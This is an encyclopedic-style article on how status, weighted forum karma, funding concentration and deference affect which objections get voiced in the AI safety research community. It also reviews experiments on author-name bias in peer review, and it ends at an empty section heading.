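# How reputation affects which objections are voiced in AI safety research

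## How researchers gain standing in the AI safety field

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses the term broadly to cover technical controls, company procedures and government standards. The field includes AI alignment, the technical problem of keeping the goals and behaviour of very capable systems compatible with human values, even when someone is trying to make them fail. The field's outer boundary is less clear. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations talk. For instance, people were studying bias in hiring software and face recognition years before a community called itself AI safety, as the researcher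 Shazeda Ahmed pointed out in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*.

The AI safety community took shape around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. The institute worked almost alone for close to a decade, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article from around the end of 2025. The field has grown quickly since, but a few well-known people, organisations and funders still have much of the influence. One worry is that newcomers who think a famous researcher is wrong will not say so, or will say so and find no readers.

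### Status, deference and the Matthew effect

Status is a person's standing among others, which earns them attention and trust before anyone has read their argument. Deference means adopting or acting on someone's view because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. Deference can be reasonable, because nobody can check everything and a researcher with a good record is worth hearing first. Status bias, which means judging the same work differently depending on who wrote it, is harder to defend.

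An objection is a reason to think that a claim, method, research agenda or organisation in the field is mistaken. Self-censorship is withholding an objection because voicing it might cause social or professional harm to oneself. Junior researchers (students, trainees and people early in their careers) depend on others for jobs, funding or references, which voicing an objection could put at risk. Outsiders, meaning critics with no position, funding or close personal ties in the community, have less to lose, but people also have less reason to listen to them.

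The best-known account of how status leads to more status in science is *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the American sociologist Robert Merton. Drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, Merton described how well-known scientists receive more recognition for a particular contribution, while scientists who have not yet made their mark go without it. The name refers to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Merton focused on joint papers, where readers credit the famous scientist rather than the unknown one, and on independent discoveries of the same thing, where the better-known scientist tends to get the honour.

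Merton extended the idea from credit to attention, arguing that a finding becomes more visible when someone of high rank presents it. He saw some use in this, since scientists face more papers than they can read and a known name helps them choose. His article was about discoveries, and it did not test whether objections fare the same way. Merton's earlier work also supplied an opposing ideal, and the norms of science that Navaie takes from it include universalism, which puts method above authority, and organised scepticism.

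### Where the research is done

AI companies employ many safety researchers and control access to the most capable models. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study these models. But company researchers do not publish freely. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, said that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release and commented mostly on how the work would look.

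Non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates frontier models, give their staff more freedom and rely heavily on donors. Until recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", in Krueger's words. Many students now study it, but university departments cannot match the computing power or pay that private money provides. Some researchers work independently on small grants.

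Much AI safety research never goes through a journal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

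Independent checking appears to be rare too. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, Navaie coded it alone, and the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Still, a reader who has neither a referee's report nor a replication must either work through the paper or judge it by who wrote it. In *An Alignment Journal*, the founders of a planned peer-reviewed journal for the field call peer review a crucial public good.

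### LessWrong, karma and the weight of a vote

Researchers gain much of their standing on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality where many alignment researchers post and debate their findings. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how the site discusses AI risk, reports that moderators review every newcomer's first contribution by hand. The Effective Altruism Forum, or EA Forum, plays a similar part for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money and work do the most good and ranks AI risk near the top.

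Readers vote posts and comments up or down. The resulting score is called karma, and it also accumulates on the author's account, where it determines how much the author's own votes count. The LessWrong user jimrandomh and others set out the scale on a help page, here as it stood in April 2025. An ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a user with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which a user casts by holding the button down, varies far more:

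| Voter's karma | Points per strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 (maximum) |

Above 1,000 karma, each doubling adds roughly one point to a user's strong vote, so a user with ten times the karma of another has far less than ten times the voting weight. The gap between veterans and newcomers is still large. One strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma cancels the strong votes of ten people who have just signed up. A strong upvote from that user also gives the author ten karma, enough to raise a beginner's strong vote from one point to two. Karma therefore measures readers' approval, with more weight given to readers who have won approval themselves.

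The EA Forum uses the same scale, and its users disagree about it. In the thread *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user complained that a couple of heavy downvotes can quickly bury a reasonable comment deep in a discussion. Another said weighted voting keeps moderation sustainable, and mostly agreed with the voters when a post's score fell below zero.

### Admission to the Alignment Forum

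The Alignment Forum, a site for specialists that the LessWrong team launched in 2018 and still runs, has stricter membership requirements. Members can post and comment there without review, and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to it. The forum's official guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, was still online in November 2026 and gives the membership as 50 to 100, but that figure dates from about 2021.

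Doing alignment research professionally, even very good research, is not enough to become a member of the AI Alignment Forum. The moderators are likely to offer membership only once several existing members are excited about a person's work. The recommended route is to write a lot of good material on LessWrong and wait for members to promote it. Non-members can also submit work directly, though review may take a few days.

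The criteria for Alignment Forum membership are a matter of judgement. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator described reading through a candidate's comments and asking "would I reliably promote content like this?", and admitted that it was hard to put into words what made a comment helpful. The moderator also said that for a while nobody had been paying active attention to adding members. Around 2021 one researcher published *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* after the moderators refused an application following what the researcher called "a long and opaque process". The refusal meant that the researcher could not answer comments on a post they had co-written. The guide now promises people whose work is promoted a part in the discussion of it, which addresses that complaint, but the standard for membership is as loose as before.

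### Training places and jobs

For early-career researchers, a place in a training programme may count for more than karma. The best known programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs participants with mentors. Transformer reported that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that admission had become nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Getting in shows that a selective programme chose the applicant, and it gives them a mentor in the field who knows their work and can vouch for it.

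Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, explained to Transformer why that second benefit is worth having. Altair only has to message someone familiar, but has to check an unknown applicant from scratch because "they're literally a random person from the internet". Most employers would recognise this reasoning. Its effect is that each job or fellowship makes the next one easier to get, much as Merton found with recognition. Experience at a leading AI company helps in the same way. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from such companies, and METR hired others from organisations close to its funders.

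### Who pays for the work

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the field's largest funder. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The comparison below comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a smaller funder, keeps up to date. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher because it also counts a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

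| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | No, but has open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
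| Six smaller funders | about $32M | about $93M | Four of the six |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient's share is about 54 per cent. These figures are approximate because many of the entries are guesses and some money appears twice. Listing the donors in separate rows also makes them look more independent than they are. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is one of the donors behind the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint grantmaking.

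Funders that take general applications account for only about $142 million of the total, or 8 per cent. Strangers can apply for more than that, because Coefficient Giving runs open calls on set topics and in September 2026 invited founders to pitch new organisations. But Manifund reports that Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research, and that Macroscopic does not answer most proposals. It therefore helps a great deal if a grantmaker has already heard of the researcher. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only two people, the staff member who investigated it and one other. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who holds a Fields Medal, got $10 million towards a new institute 12 days after a first conversation.

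Newcomers have relied on smaller sums. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, totalling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, has replaced it with a fund for individuals and young projects, with about $1 million to start.

New money may reduce Coefficient's influence, though it would tie the field more closely to the AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a forecast by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI fortunes would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since listed, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for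 a Charitable Windfall*. Existing donors may not be much more independent of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Moskovitz and of Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, already depend heavily on AI.

### Overlapping ties, and an outside study of the field

People who give others standing in one part of the field often have standing in another. Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation behind LessWrong, also launched Lightcone Commons, and the evaluators who advise on its grants include Yudkowsky and other writers with large followings on the forum. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, set up that centre, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer, which reported those last connections, gets most of its funding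 from Coefficient.

Transformer reported that safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area commonly have close friends and partners in neighbouring offices or at the AI companies. Its sources thought that people generally handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith. Critics within machine learning still suspect that this closeness lets a few ideas dominate. They cite the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network.

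*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, is the fullest academic description of the AI safety community. An "epistemic culture" is a community's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed told Overthink that the team began in 2022 by looking at who received grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The paper describes the community's central ideas and practices. According to Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), it covers four settings: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

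Ahmed and colleagues concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the very long-term future had merged into a single community, where recruitment and research reinforce each other. Career advice and forums draw people in, newcomers write research for those forums, and members who later join companies, universities and policy organisations bring the ideas with them. Ahmed told Overthink that recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from philosophy and physics, and tended to have read the same few books.

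The authors approached the community as critics, and the paper appeared in a special issue on power in AI whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed and the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In explaining this arrangement, the editors said that several of the papers had struggled to find a publisher, which Metcalf blamed on pressure in computing research against criticising one's own community. The study is most useful on how people enter the field and how its ideas spread, but it did not measure whether members judge an argument by its author. Ahmed told Hendrix that the community's boundary is more porous than it looks, because some computer science professors took FTX money as they would any other grant, without asking what project lay behind it.

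## Three views of what the hierarchy does to dissent

Insiders broadly agree that influence in and around AI safety is unequal, but they disagree about how this affects objections. Some think the inequality suppresses objections (the suppression view). Others think the community rewards criticism and the objections that have no effect are mostly weak (the merit view). A third group accepts that beginners and outsiders are listened to less, and thinks this is mostly as it should be (the filter view).

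Most of the argument has taken place in forum posts and comments by people describing their own community. Much of it is testimony, and much is about effective altruism in general rather than AI safety.

### The suppression view

About ten members of the effective altruism movement set out this view at length in *Doing EA Better*, which they posted anonymously in January 2023 as "ConcernedEAs". They criticized the whole movement, but most of them worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and took most of their examples from that field.

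The authors agree that effective altruists enjoy a certain kind of criticism. A "shallow" critique proposes an adjustment in the community's own vocabulary, such as rating some project 12 per cent higher. A "deep" critique suggests that people have spent years on the wrong thing, attacks a prominent figure's ideas, or reads as if an outsider wrote it. They love the movement's openness to shallow critiques but think it resists deep ones.

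ConcernedEAs' explanation starts with money and does not require any funder to act in bad faith. Work on existential risk depends on a few funders who know one another. Prominent funders have said that applicants may disagree with them, and ConcernedEAs believe they mean it. Applicants cannot check this promise, but they can see that few deep critiques get funded, that grantmakers have similar backgrounds and opinions, and that some grantmakers have publicly dismissed scientific work because the scientists were not "value-aligned" enough. Applicants may also fear that if they admit unorthodox views to one funder, the rest will hear about it. So a person with a promising project that could pass for a deep critique sensibly drops it. For most people, ConcernedEAs write, "the only robust strategy is to keep your mouth shut". They said they would probably stay anonymous themselves until someone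 sent "costly signals" that deep criticism was safe, meaning actions that a person who did not mean it would be unwilling to take.

The second half of the argument concerns the phrase "value-aligned", which sounds like a shared wish to do as much good as possible. The authors argue that in practice it also includes accepting utilitarianism, longtermism (the belief that influencing the far future is a key moral priority) and a habit of putting numerical probabilities on one's beliefs. None of this follows from wanting to do good, but a person who objects to any of it may get a reputation for "poor epistemics", or bad reasoning. The authors report that critics learn to pretend to be deferential or stupid, and to ask questions that hint at an objection without stating it.

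An EA Forum commenter made a milder version of this point about AI safety itself. On first joining LessWrong, the commenter noticed that two ideas were more or less doctrines. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The other is instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with very different goals would still pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. People who challenged either idea were received coolly, or at least expected to make a very strong case. But the commenter believes both ideas and finds the community much more open to dissent than most political movements.

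*Doing EA Better* also blames the EA Forum's voting system. A new user who sees a comment with a score of −5 from 15 votes will probably assume that ten people disliked it and five liked it. On the forum's scale, 13 ordinary upvotes and two strong downvotes from users with 10,000 karma give the same score. The forum hides comments that fall below a certain score. *Doing EA Better* recommends one vote per person.

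Money and votes may not be the only things that discourage dissent. *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism*, a post by another insider, describes people who have come to fear each other and the community itself. According to the post, someone will treat any suggestion for improving an organisation as sabotage, and the hostility makes suggesting improvements too much trouble. If that is right, a wider choice of funders would help only a little.

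### The merit view

ConcernedEAs later reposted part of their essay as *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*. The main reply, in the comments, was that every community has to reject most of the criticism it receives, because much of it is bad. One commenter called this the paradox of open-mindedness: people should be open to good critiques without wasting time on poor ones. A list of rejected objections therefore proves little until somebody shows that the objections were good. The commenter thought ConcernedEAs had skipped this step and assumed that effective altruists dismissed anti-capitalist critiques out of closed-mindedness.

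Another commenter used the philosopher Alice Crary's essay "Against Effective Altruism" as an example. The essay calls part of the movement "a textbook case of moral corruption". The commenter thought that Crary took the anti-capitalist case for granted, that the right response was to explain clearly why she was wrong, and that no movement could be expected to fund such a critic with enthusiasm. Several people also doubted that the authors would be as keen to hear deep critiques from the political right.

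Someone then asked for one concrete, high-quality deep critique that had not received proper consideration. A reader pointed to an essay that ConcernedEAs had already cited. The essay, entered under a pseudonym in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, warned that taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried created conflicts of interest. It won nothing, and Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. One commenter thought the essay would have had more effect if it had focused less on conflicts of interest in general and more on saying that crypto was bad. Another replied that it had said exactly that. This is only one essay, and it looks better in hindsight, but cases like it are hard to explain on the merit view.

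Holders of the merit view also have examples. A former researcher at a central effective altruism organisation recalled that Leopold Aschenbrenner had been "richly rewarded" for a critique of the movement's ideas on economic growth, despite being very young. A post that used interest rates to challenge the community's AI forecasts also won a lot of support, though the former researcher had never heard of its authors. These cases count against the idea that only famous people may disagree. But both critiques used economic arguments, a style the movement likes, so ConcernedEAs could call them shallow.

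ConcernedEAs had told the former researcher that a chilling effect leaves few examples because it keeps critiques from appearing. That is true, but it means the public record cannot settle the matter, since good deep critiques would be scarce if people were afraid to write them and also if there were few to write. The former researcher answered that it was circular to publish under a pseudonym and then cite the pseudonym as proof that people need one. People also use pseudonyms for different reasons. One pseudonymous critic commented on the reposted essay that spreading the movement's power more widely would not have persuaded them to use their real name.

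Deference is hard to observe for a similar reason. In a separate EA Forum discussion, a commenter denied that the community defers much to its founders. The commenter said people discuss the founders' ideas because the ideas are good, and that when many people find an idea persuasive, "from the outside this looks like deference". As evidence, the commenter cited a running joke that disagreeing with Yudkowsky is LessWrong's favourite activity, and a post by William MacAskill, an effective altruism founder, that readers admired even though they mostly rejected its conclusion. Another participant said that anyone with a good idea can post it on a public forum and expect somebody influential to read it.

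Some of the disagreement is about what to compare effective altruism with. A commenter with experience of charities and academia found people there "far pricklier far faster" than effective altruists. ConcernedEAs could accept that and still think the movement is too closed for the problems it has taken on.

### The filter view

People who defend the filter argue that attention is scarce. A Google DeepMind researcher wrote on the EA Forum that they decide whether to answer a post by asking how likely they are to learn something or change their mind. They expect to learn little from someone who has not thought much about AI alignment, because they already have standard answers to the obvious objections. They would take an objection to the whole field much more seriously from someone who clearly understood the case for the field and still disagreed. The researcher is filtering for knowledge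 of the arguments rather than fame, but a busy reader often has to guess how much a stranger knows, and a familiar name is one of the few clues.

On this view, most beginners' ideas are also poor. In a discussion of advice for young researchers, one alignment researcher guessed that more than 95 per cent of new doctoral students in AI at Berkeley, a very selective programme, arrive with bad research ideas because they do not know the existing work, have misunderstood what the field is trying to do, or lack hands-on experience. The researcher advised students to defer to experts for about three years when choosing projects, and then to trust their own intuitions. The advice did not cover what to believe, and the researcher added that many students remain too deferential throughout their doctorates.

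Nobody had surveyed the students, and another participant guessed quite differently. This participant had taught at a selective summer programme and thought about 20 per cent of its students had generally good ideas while still at school or in their first year at university. The participant would often prefer such students to look for places where their professors were confused. Three years is long enough to retrain a person's taste, and someone who starts with a better question than the experts' may forget it by the end. The first researcher agreed that this could happen but would still bet against any particular beginner.

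MATS, the training programme, has to take a position on this because it pairs newcomers with mentors. One of its organisers said that the field would fill with naive and overconfident opinions if nobody absorbed what the experts know, but would get stuck in its current ideas if everybody merely deferred. MATS therefore chooses people partly for their ability to learn from a mentor, and also has them examine their assumptions and debate with their peers. A commenter thought too little deference was the greater danger, because beginners who avoid deferring to experts often end up learning from other beginners. The commenter wanted more mentors who did not regard deference as bad.

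Hierarchy could protect a community's thinking. When people of equal standing copy one another, someone can hear their own opinion repeated back and mistake it for independent support. One EA Forum commenter argued that this happens less when junior people defer to senior people but rarely the reverse, and when senior people gain status by disagreeing with each other. The argument depends on able newcomers rising quickly, which the commenter believed they could do.

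### Whether fame is a fair guide

Philosophers of science have examined a more general form of the filter view. In *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science*, Strevens (2006) argues that the Matthew effect, once properly explained, gives people the credit they deserve. Scientists, even the eminent ones who benefit from the effect, tend to regard it as a fault in how science assigns credit. Strevens had earlier defended giving all the credit to the first discoverer, on the ground that credit should reflect the benefit a person brings to society. By the same reasoning, extra credit for a famous scientist could be fair if the famous name leads others to trust and use a result sooner.

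This defence of how science distributes credit fits objections badly. An objection that nobody reads benefits nobody, so on this view its author deserves no credit, however sound the objection is. Schneider and Rubin give an example from physics in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*. In 1932 John von Neumann published what looked like a proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann, who had trained as a mathematician but saw herself as a philosopher, found a flaw in it in 1935. Her criticism had no impact. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964 and received the credit.

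Hermann was a woman and a philosopher in a hostile field, but Bell also had a better case. By 1964 he could point to a working theory of the kind that von Neumann had supposedly ruled out, whereas Hermann had only been able to say that one might exist. Schneider and Rubin think that credit usually goes to whoever people hear about first. News travels through personal networks, so well-connected scientists gain prestige even if nobody is biased and their work is no better.

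In *Academic superstars*, Heesen (2016) asks whether unequal attention helps science at all. In his mathematical model, researchers choose what to read purely by its value to them, and small differences in quality are enough to give a few papers most of the readers. Concentrated attention therefore does not show that anyone is judging by name. Heesen argues that the inequality is useful if most stars are competent, because their past work then helps others predict whose future work will be good. It is not useful if most stars were lucky, but their records would look the same in both cases.

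A simple example shows how luck can dominate. Each scientist runs an experiment five times, and those who succeed every time become stars. A good scientist succeeds 80 per cent of the time and an average one 50 per cent. The chance of becoming a star is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, for a good scientist and 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, for an average one. If one scientist in a hundred is good, then

P(good | star) = (0.328 × 0.01) / (0.328 × 0.01 + 0.031 × 0.99) ≈ 0.10.

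About nine stars in ten are therefore average scientists who got lucky. Heesen proves that the share of good scientists among the stars can be arbitrarily small if good scientists are rare enough. Still, a star in this example is about ten times as likely to be good as a scientist picked at random. That is a decent reason to read the star's paper first, but not to assume that the star is right when an unknown researcher objects.

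### Deferring openly

Some writers accept that deference is necessary and try to limit the damage it does. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, distinguishes between believing people because they probably know better and going along with them because they are in charge. Large projects need the second kind, but it does not require anybody to change their mind. An employee can carry out a manager's plan while telling the manager that another plan looks better. Cotton-Barratt would like more people to take jobs on research agendas they only half believe in, because the alternative is social pressure to believe in them.

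Confusing the two does harm. Senior people like it when others reach the same conclusions independently, because it suggests that everyone involved has good judgement. Junior people therefore have a reason to present a borrowed opinion as their own. Cotton-Barratt recommends that people learning a subject with something like agreed measures of progress defer early on, while staying curious about why the experts might be right. He is less sure what to advise for subjects without such measures. Much of alignment research arguably lacks them, which would weaken the case for telling its beginners to defer.

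Tsvi, a LessWrong author, is more worried. *Dangers of deference*, from September 2022, lists ways deference can damage a group. People who adopt a belief by deferring don't get the reasoning behind it, so they can't revise it properly when new evidence arrives. If they plan to keep deferring, they also have little reason to look for new evidence. If one person works out an answer and nine others adopt it, a newcomer who asks all ten will count one piece of evidence ten times. The problem gets worse when people choose whom to trust by looking at whom others already trust, which is close to a Matthew effect for belief.

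Tsvi's later essay, *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025), applies this to AI safety. In 2016, when people asked why he was working on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), he gave a long technical justification. He now wishes he had said he was working on it mainly because Yudkowsky was. He regards Yudkowsky as the best strategic thinker on the subject but still thinks the deference did harm, because too many people went into technical research and too few tried to persuade the world not to build the technology. He proposes that people say when they are deferring, so that critics can respond to one person's argument instead of fighting what appears to be a consensus. He made the same complaint about the widespread belief that human-level AI was less than a decade away. He thought many people who held it were repeating others, though a repeated forecast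 can be correct.

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, objected that this excused people too easily. In Dai's view, people who spend their careers on AI risk could have studied its central strategic questions for themselves, even though nobody can be an expert on everything. Dai had argued against several of Yudkowsky's choices at the time and wanted to know why so few others had noticed the problems. Tsvi replied that he had for years been telling newcomers to defer less, and that some deference would remain whatever he told them.

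The exchange turned sour, and Tsvi banned Dai from commenting on his posts, saying Dai had misread him, though Tsvi later withdrew that description. The site's weighted voting helped this objection. Dai's opening comment had a score of 31 from 15 votes by the time of the ban, but Dai warned against reading too much into that, because an early strong upvote had put the comment on the front page, where more people could vote for it.

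### Longino's tempered equality

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that evidence supports a theory only in combination with background assumptions. A link between a hormone and a behaviour, for example, suggests that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one already assumes that hormones drive such processes. People often do not notice that they are making such assumptions, so a community needs critics with other points of view to correct its mistakes.

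Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), sets four conditions for criticism to do this job:

- The community has recognised places for criticism.
- Its beliefs change over time in response, so that it does more than tolerate dissent.
- It has public standards that anyone can appeal to, and these standards are themselves open to criticism.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement does not come from power or from shutting people out.

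Longino says that the last condition creates duties of inclusion but does not give everyone equal authority on every subject regardless of training or record. She later called it "tempered equality of intellectual authority". Under her public standards, a community has to answer only the criticisms that bear on its goals. She could therefore accept much of what the mentors say about beginners, and she would not ask effective altruists to adopt Crary's conclusions.

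Longino differs from the filter view in judging the community as a whole. Each busy researcher may have a good reason to skip a particular stranger's objection, but if they all skip the same ones, the community excludes a point of view without anyone deciding to. A community can also meet all four of her conditions and still be wrong. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, she points out that assumptions every member shares escape criticism, and may even grow stronger for having survived so much debate. She proposes inviting criticism from other communities. A group that learns that one of its assumptions lacks firm support may keep it but should hold it with less confidence. The risk of shared assumptions matters in AI safety because, as Shazeda Ahmed observed, the field's recruits tended to have read the same few books.

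### Where the views part

Behind the differences in values there are four questions of fact.

1. **Does status change how people judge the same argument?** If the merit view is right, it should make little difference. Defenders of the filter can accept that a known name decides what people read first, but they have no good reason to want it to affect the verdict once people have read the argument. Researchers can test this by showing the same text to different readers under different names.

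2. **Do people hold back objections?** Forum archives cannot answer this, since they contain only what people posted. The reason for a silence matters too. A student who says nothing because the supervisor is probably right is deferring, while one who says nothing for fear of losing a reference is censoring themselves. The filter view defends only the student who defers.

3. **Do critics pay a penalty?** People can be afraid of something that rarely happens. ConcernedEAs cite Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who said that a critical paper had cost them friends and collaborators, and the former researcher quoted above had seen no evidence for their account. The critics who do publish may also be those with the least to lose, in which case their experience would make criticism look safer than it is for everyone else.

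4. **What does the field lose?** If nearly all the missing objections are poor ones, even a biased filter does little damage. The cost depends on how often a good objection is among them and how soon somebody with more standing makes the same point, which in Hermann's case took 29 years. It also depends on who is left to check an argument, since the people who bother to engage with it may be the ones who already found it plausible.

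## Whether the same argument is judged differently when its author is famous

Researchers can measure status bias by giving different people the same work under different names. They have done this with journal papers, conference submissions and technical proposals, and have also compared scientists who narrowly won or missed a grant. The studies described here show how much a name can change the verdict on the same text, but none tested objections, and only one, on how far AI safety researchers agree, took place in that field.

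### The same text under different names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) is based on an experiment with a finance paper whose two real authors had very different standing. Vernon Smith won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar. Sabiou Inoua was an early-career research associate with 42 citations. Both worked at Chapman University, so a more prestigious employer could not explain any difference. The experimenters kept the paper off the internet until the experiment was over. An editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, also one of the experimenters, invited 3,299 researchers to review it.

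The manuscript named only Smith, only Inoua, or no author. In the main comparison, the invitation was anonymous, so reviewers agreed to read the paper before they knew who wrote it. Two further groups saw the author's name in both the invitation and the manuscript.

| Name in invitation | Name on paper | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
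| None | None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% | 30% | 36% | 15% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 4% |

When invitations were anonymous, 23 per cent of reviewers recommended rejecting the paper under Smith's name, 48 per cent under no name and 65 per cent under Inoua's. These differences matter to an author because, in recent years, the journal had eventually published 93 per cent of the papers it sent back for revision.

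The name also changed what reviewers thought of the reasoning. About a fifth of those who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with just over a third of those who saw no name and about three fifths of those who saw Smith's. This result is the most relevant to objections, because anyone weighing an objection has to decide whether its conclusion follows. Highly cited reviewers were influenced as much as the others. The experimenters suspect a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to whatever that person produces, but could not test this. Flattery is an unlikely explanation, because Smith would never learn who had written which review.

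Reviewers who knew from the start that they would be reading Inoua (last row of the table) were milder than those who found out later, and their rejection rate of 52 per cent was not significantly different from the rate for the anonymous paper. People willing to review an unknown author may be more sympathetic. Many journals name the author in the invitation, so in practice the penalty for being unknown may be small. Smith's advantage was just as large whether reviewers learned the name at the start or later. When authors compete for a fixed number of places, though, favouring famous authors hurts unknown ones about as much as penalising them directly would.

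The experiment tested only one paper in one field, and few people are as eminent as a Nobel laureate. Reviewers also knew they were taking part in a study, though not what it was about. Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned, so the experimenters could not rule out racial prejudice. The experiment also doesn't show which verdict the paper deserved, and reviewers who weren't shown an author's name split almost evenly on whether to reject it.

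In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) studied how authors' fame affected reviews of 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split reviewers into those who could see authors' names and those who could not, and gave nearly every paper two reviewers from each group. They counted authors as famous if they had at least 100 publications, including at least three papers at earlier meetings of the conference.

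When reviewers could see the names, having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review by an estimated 1.63. The figure was 1.58 for authors from a top university and 2.10 for authors from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper would otherwise have had a 30 per cent chance of a positive review, a famous author would raise that to about 41 per cent, and an author from one of the four companies would raise it to about 47 per cent. By comparison, Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a "reject" by about 3.2, relative to no name. The company effect is relevant here because many AI safety researchers work at large AI companies.

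These estimates are less secure than Huber's because each paper was attributed only to its real authors, so the experimenters had to adjust for its quality using scores from reviewers who could not see names. Those scores are a rough measure of quality, since two such reviewers of the same paper agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, the scores would miss some of the difference, and the experimenters would mistake it for an effect of the name. The experiment also stopped before the organisers made their final decisions.

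Older experiments are harder to interpret. As Tomkins and colleagues recount, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. But nobody resubmitted the papers under their original names for comparison, and reviewers are inconsistent enough that some would probably have been rejected anyway. Rebecca Blank's experiment with 1,498 economics papers did have a comparison group. Whether reviewers knew who the authors were made little difference for those at the top and bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers knew.

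Other work is also mixed. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports only weak evidence of such bias in the judging of abstracts. According to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, controlled experiments on bias in peer review are few, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions. It would be unwise to assume that Huber's very large effect is typical.

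### How names attract readers

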